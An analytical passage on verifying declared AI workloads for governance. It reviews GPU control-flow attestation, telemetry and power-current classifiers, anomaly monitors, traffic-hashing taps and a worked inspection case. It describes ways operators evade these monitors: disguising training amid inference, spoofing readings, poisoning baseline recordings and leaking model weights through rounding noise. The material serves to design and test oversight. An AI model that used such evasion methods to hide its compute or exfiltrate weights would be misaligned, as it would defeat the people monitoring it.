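A hash taken at loading time identifies the program that started. But an attacker can exploit a bug to make an unaltered program jump to the wrong place in its own code. Control-flow attestation records the path that the program actually takes. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, extend this method from CPUs to programs that also use a GPU:

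1. Before the program runs, the verifier works out which blocks of its code may follow which. For each place where the CPU launches a GPU kernel, the verifier also needs a list of the permitted kernels and numbers of threads.
2. During the run, added code records each block as it starts. A GPU runs thousands of threads, but in groups of 32, called warps, that normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore keeps one record per warp. If the threads in a warp take different branches, each branch gets its own record.
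3. At every kernel launch, WarpGuard records the kernel's hash, the number of threads and the place in the CPU program that launched it.
4. The verifier compares all these records with what it worked out beforehand.

In one test, Lindenmeier and colleagues exploited a known type of memory bug to divert a GPU kernel into a function it should never have called. All the code was genuine, so a hash check would have passed, but the verifier detected the forbidden jump. They argue that the design would also expose an attacker who swapped one approved kernel for another, but they did not test this. With the prototype, a person still has to read the list of launches to find such a swap.

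These launch records could be more useful to an inspector than the paths inside kernels, because training and inference differ mainly in the order of their operations.

WarpGuard is far from suited to that use, however. It protects a machine's owner from an intruder, so it trusts the operating system, the drivers and the recording software, all of which an operator under inspection controls. It also can't check kernels that a program compiles while running, as PyTorch sometimes does.

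Recording also slows the programs down. Across eight AI inference programs, recording only the start of each function cut speed by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and recording every block cut it by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Even at the lowest figure, a data centre would need nearly twice as many GPUs for the same work. Lindenmeier and colleagues, who mostly work at NVIDIA, describe the overhead as moderate, which may be fair for the small robotics board they used. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so hardware support could reduce it considerably.

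### Recognising training from telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognise training from nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide. These cover how busy the chip and its memory are, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the host. Collecting them once per second doesn't slow the job or reveal its code or data.

The collection contains 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads, and 19 non-AI workloads such as physics simulations and video rendering, though a table in the same paper lists only 16 non-AI workloads. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200.

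A random forest classified overlapping 30-second windows of the readings as training or non-training. Its inputs were 166 numbers per window, including averages, variability and how regularly the power rises and falls. The changes over time matter because a single measure can be ambiguous. In a separate test, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training.

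The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and raised false alarms on 3.06% of the others. The test data may have included new runs of workloads the classifier had already seen, but this probably made little difference, because accuracy was still 97.6% when Rahman and Tajdari held out each ordinary workload completely.

The 3.06% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A GPU that serves a model all day runs for 2,880 consecutive 30-second windows, and about 88 of them would trigger a false alarm. In practice, a few unusual serving jobs probably cause most of the errors. The tests also did not include a service answering many users at once, which is the case an inspector would see most often.

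**Disguised training.** Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed ways to disguise training from the current classifier, then retrained the classifier on them. They grouped the disguises into 20 families. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left out each family in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one left out. The detection rate averaged 92.2%, with a range of 42.6% to 100% across families, and was below 90% for five of them.

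The lowest figure is for a disguised workload that trained only a small addition to a model, mixed in with a lot of ordinary inference. The designers of that disguise also knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Once the training data included examples from a family, the classifier detected every member of that family. All the disguises used PyTorch, and an operator who wrote custom kernels might evade the classifier more often.

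Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use is the hardest sign of training to hide, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as inference. This limits how much training an operator can do with a given amount of energy, but an inspector would need a reliable count of the tokens served to detect training from energy use.

The host's software could replace the GPU's readings with old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume three protections that they did not build: tamper-proof access to the counters, signed telemetry, and attestation of the monitoring program. Their cloud scenario assumes that the provider controls the host, but a tenant with a GPU to itself usually installs the driver, so the readings would pass through the tenant's software before reaching the provider.

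A meter outside the computer can measure some of the power use that the GPU's own readings leave out. On one desktop machine, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug. Ordinary jobs drew 68 to 80 watts beyond what the GPU reported. Some of the disguised jobs drew 180 to 230 watts more, because they kept the CPU busy.

### Measuring the current from outside

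An inspector can avoid the host's software by measuring the GPU's supply current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. The coil senses changes in the current from the magnetic field around the cables. They recorded five seconds at a time at ten million samples per second.

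The 930 ordinary traces cover 17 language models, each running inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI tasks. Each workload was recorded ten times. A random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work, mainly by how the signal was spread across frequencies. It classified 97% of the traces correctly, including those from language models absent from its training data. Labelling every trace as training would have been correct for 55%.

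The weight update was the clearest sign of training. The GPU's arithmetic units are busy while data passes forwards and backwards through the layers, but the update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the current dips briefly and has a distinct frequency pattern. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer samples, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

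Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference by one of four methods. They trained the classifier on three of the methods and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each method. It detected at least 99% of the traces for three of the methods, but only 48 to 88% for the remaining one, which again hid small updates amid a lot of inference.

Adding a rule that detects the dip in current raised this to at least 98%. That figure is less convincing than the others because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch this disguise. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set its threshold.

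The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. At 69%, the same run would take more than three times as long or need more than three times as many GPUs. That is a substantial burden for a large training run but perhaps tolerable for a small adaptation of an existing model.

The inspector owns the probe, and no software on the machine can change its readings. The operator could still tamper with the cables or the probe, so the inspector would need seals, cameras or a permanent presence on site.

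### Looking for anything undeclared

Both classifiers need examples of training, including disguised training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) avoids this need by recording only what the operator has declared and looking for anything that differs from it.

The declared work was serving a small language model on one H200, which involved reading prompts, generating answers and waiting. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and measures how quickly each window is separated from the rest. Windows unlike the declared work separate quickly and get a high score. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

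On the test day, Kimpson hid periods of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes within the declared serving. The monitor detected all 188 periods that the recording captured in full, after a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm test consisted mostly of waiting, with less than half an hour of serving. The monitor raised no false alarms during serving, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of about six per hour, or 150 a day, for each GPU. Kimpson also did not test the kind of disguise that had worked best against the other two classifiers, so the 188 detections are not evidence that the monitor would catch that disguise.

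An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm was on almost continuously while the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. A program that computed weight updates and threw them away also triggered it. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have a legitimate cause.

The recordings of declared work are a weak point because the operator controls the GPU while the inspector makes them. If the operator secretly trains during this period, the monitor may learn to accept training. Kimpson found that including about 5% training in the recordings used to set the threshold was enough to stop the monitor from raising any alarm during one of the test runs.

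The inspector should therefore supervise the recording and later test the monitor with known training that resembles what an operator might hide. The recording should also cover several days, because in a rough check, recordings from a single day led to false alarms on 29% of the same kind of serving on other days. If an operator forgot to declare a workload, the problem would be more obvious, because the alarm would stay on whenever that workload ran.

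Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published traces and applied them to the new recordings. The version that had learned from examples of disguised workloads labelled all the declared prompt reading as training. The version without those examples labelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading as training, but completely missed one of three runs in which training and serving shared the GPU. The comparison is imperfect because the equipment differed and the rebuilt classifier was less accurate than the original even on the original traces. It still suggests that an inspector can't rely on a classifier from one laboratory at another site without testing it there first.

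### Linking declared jobs to traffic

Cankaya and colleagues' taps, which hash all the data entering or leaving a data centre, provide evidence about a job's inputs and outputs. The operator has to store the data behind the hashes. For a declared inference service, the inspector could check it as follows:

1. The inspector picks one of the recorded hashes.
2. The operator sends the corresponding prompts and answers to a closed verification facility, which can run the declared model but doesn't show any of this material to the inspector.
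3. The facility runs the model on the prompts again, rebuilds the network packets and hashes them.
4. If the result equals the recorded hash, the declared model and prompts account for the output that left the building.

If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, an inspector who checks 3,200 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there is.

The inspector and the operator do not share a processor. The inspector supplies the device that computes the hashes, and an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector. The operator can then recompute the hashes to check that the device sends nothing else.

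The inspector worries, conversely, that the operator will smuggle out data in the parts of a network packet that the sender may choose freely, such as port numbers. A filter overwrites these parts with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the filter combines the two bit by bit. Both sides can check through splitters that the filter used the result. The filter also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't easily carry a message.

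Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that together produce 200 million tokens per second. If each token is sent in a 200-byte message, the operator has to store about 1,260 petabytes per year. At €500 per 28-terabyte disk, the disks cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The inspector would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes, which would cost about €3.6 million at the same price per disk.

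These estimates of the amount of data are deliberately high, and grouping tokens or compressing the records could reduce them greatly. They cover only the disks, so the verification facility and physically guarding the site would cost extra. Nobody has built the complete system yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, because rounding errors depend on how the hardware orders its calculations. The facility has to tolerate these differences, so an operator could still leak data by hiding about 0.1 bits in each token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes every calculation exactly repeatable would largely prevent this leak, and some developers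 already use it.

### From one GPU to shared chips and clusters

Nearly all these measurements come from a single GPU or a single server. In some of Kimpson's experiments, training and serving ran as two programs on one GPU, with the driver alternating between them. The monitor detected every window in which this happened, though by a thin margin in the hardest case. None of the experiments covered separate hardware partitions, where several tenants compute at the same time and the probe measures their combined current.

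Sharing would also make the declared recordings harder to prepare. With ten approved workloads and two tenants per chip, there are 55 possible pairs, including pairs of the same workload. The inspector might have to record each pair, perhaps at several load levels.

Training could be easier to recognise when it uses more GPUs, because GPUs that train a model together have to exchange data regularly, which is difficult to hide. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with up to eight data-centre GPUs and detected 99.6 to 100% of the disguised training that used several of them, even when the classifier had not been trained on the disguise. But a frontier run uses thousands of servers connected by a different kind of network, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test training across more than one server.

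False alarms become a greater problem with scale. If each of 10,000 GPUs raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the inspector would receive more than 1,100 per hour. The inspector would do better to ignore isolated alarms and look for many GPUs that raise one together, as they would in a large training run. But many GPUs could also raise false alarms together if the operator installs new serving software everywhere on the same day.

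A single meter for the whole site would be much simpler than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a data centre with one dominant workload and a background of smaller training jobs. Its detector looks for the steady rhythm of a large training run, even if the frequency drifts slowly. It found training hidden in declared inference, but only in simulated power data.

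Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about power readings because they consider a different task, finding an undeclared site from outside. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which the electricity company can see, but many other industrial users have similar loads. The chips exchange updates over the internal network, where outsiders can't observe the traffic. Inspectors at a declared site have a much easier task because they already know where the chips are and have a meter there.

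*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers as the simulation, examines how much hidden computation of any type would be consistent with a power record. The upper limit is much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work. As a simplified example, suppose a site used 100 megawatt-hours and the declared work should have needed between 85 and 105. Up to 15 megawatt-hours could have gone into something else. If rerunning the work narrows the range to between 97 and 99, that maximum falls to 3.

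### A passed attestation and a suspicious trace

Suppose an operator declares that 1,000 H100s serve one fixed model. The GPUs' signed reports match the reference values and have valid certificates and fresh nonces. But one night, a classifier labels six hours of electrical current readings from one GPU as training.

The two results are compatible, because NVIDIA's standard firmware runs both training and inference. The inspector can conclude that the GPU had approved firmware when it signed its reports, and that the current it drew that night resembled training more than inference. These findings don't establish that the declaration was false or that the operator trained a forbidden model, because an unusual mix of prompts, an undeclared test program or a faulty probe could also explain the current readings.

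The strength of the suspicion depends partly on how common hidden training is. At the telemetry study's error rates, a training window is about 32 times as likely to be flagged as any other window. If one in 1,000 GPUs declared for inference were secretly training, a single flagged window would mean only a 3% chance of training. Six hours of flagged windows, 720 in all, would be much stronger evidence, but the windows are not independent, because one unusual serving job could cause the same false alarm throughout.

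The amount of computing also matters. At the speed assumed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, one H100 performs about 2 × 10^19 operations in six hours, far below the 10^22 at which monitoring begins. All 1,000 together would perform about 2 × 10^22, which is above that threshold.

The inspector should therefore request the following, in this order:

1. The operator keeps all logs and readings from that night and doesn't restart or update the machines. The inspector saves the raw trace and obtains new signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU.
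2. The operator provides readings from the other 999 GPUs and records of the traffic between them. Regular bursts across many chips would suggest one large training run.
3. The operator lists the programs, model files and requests that the GPU handled during those six hours. Workload certificates would provide such a list in signed form if chips could produce them.
4. The GPU repeats the declared work under supervision, with the same probe attached.
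5. The inspector compares the hashes of the model files with earlier ones and reviews the code of any program that wrote new weights. If the site has traffic taps, the inspector also checks a sample of that night's outputs.

If the repeated work produces the same pattern, the alarm was probably false, and the new recording can help prevent another false alarm. If the pattern is different, the GPU probably ran something that is not on the operator's list. The inspector would still have to find the program or its results to establish that the unlisted work was training.

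An unchanged model file does not confirm the operator's declaration, because training could have used a separate copy. If the operator can't produce the logs or refuses to repeat the work, the inspector should report that the declaration remains unverified for those six hours and extend the inspection to the other GPUs.
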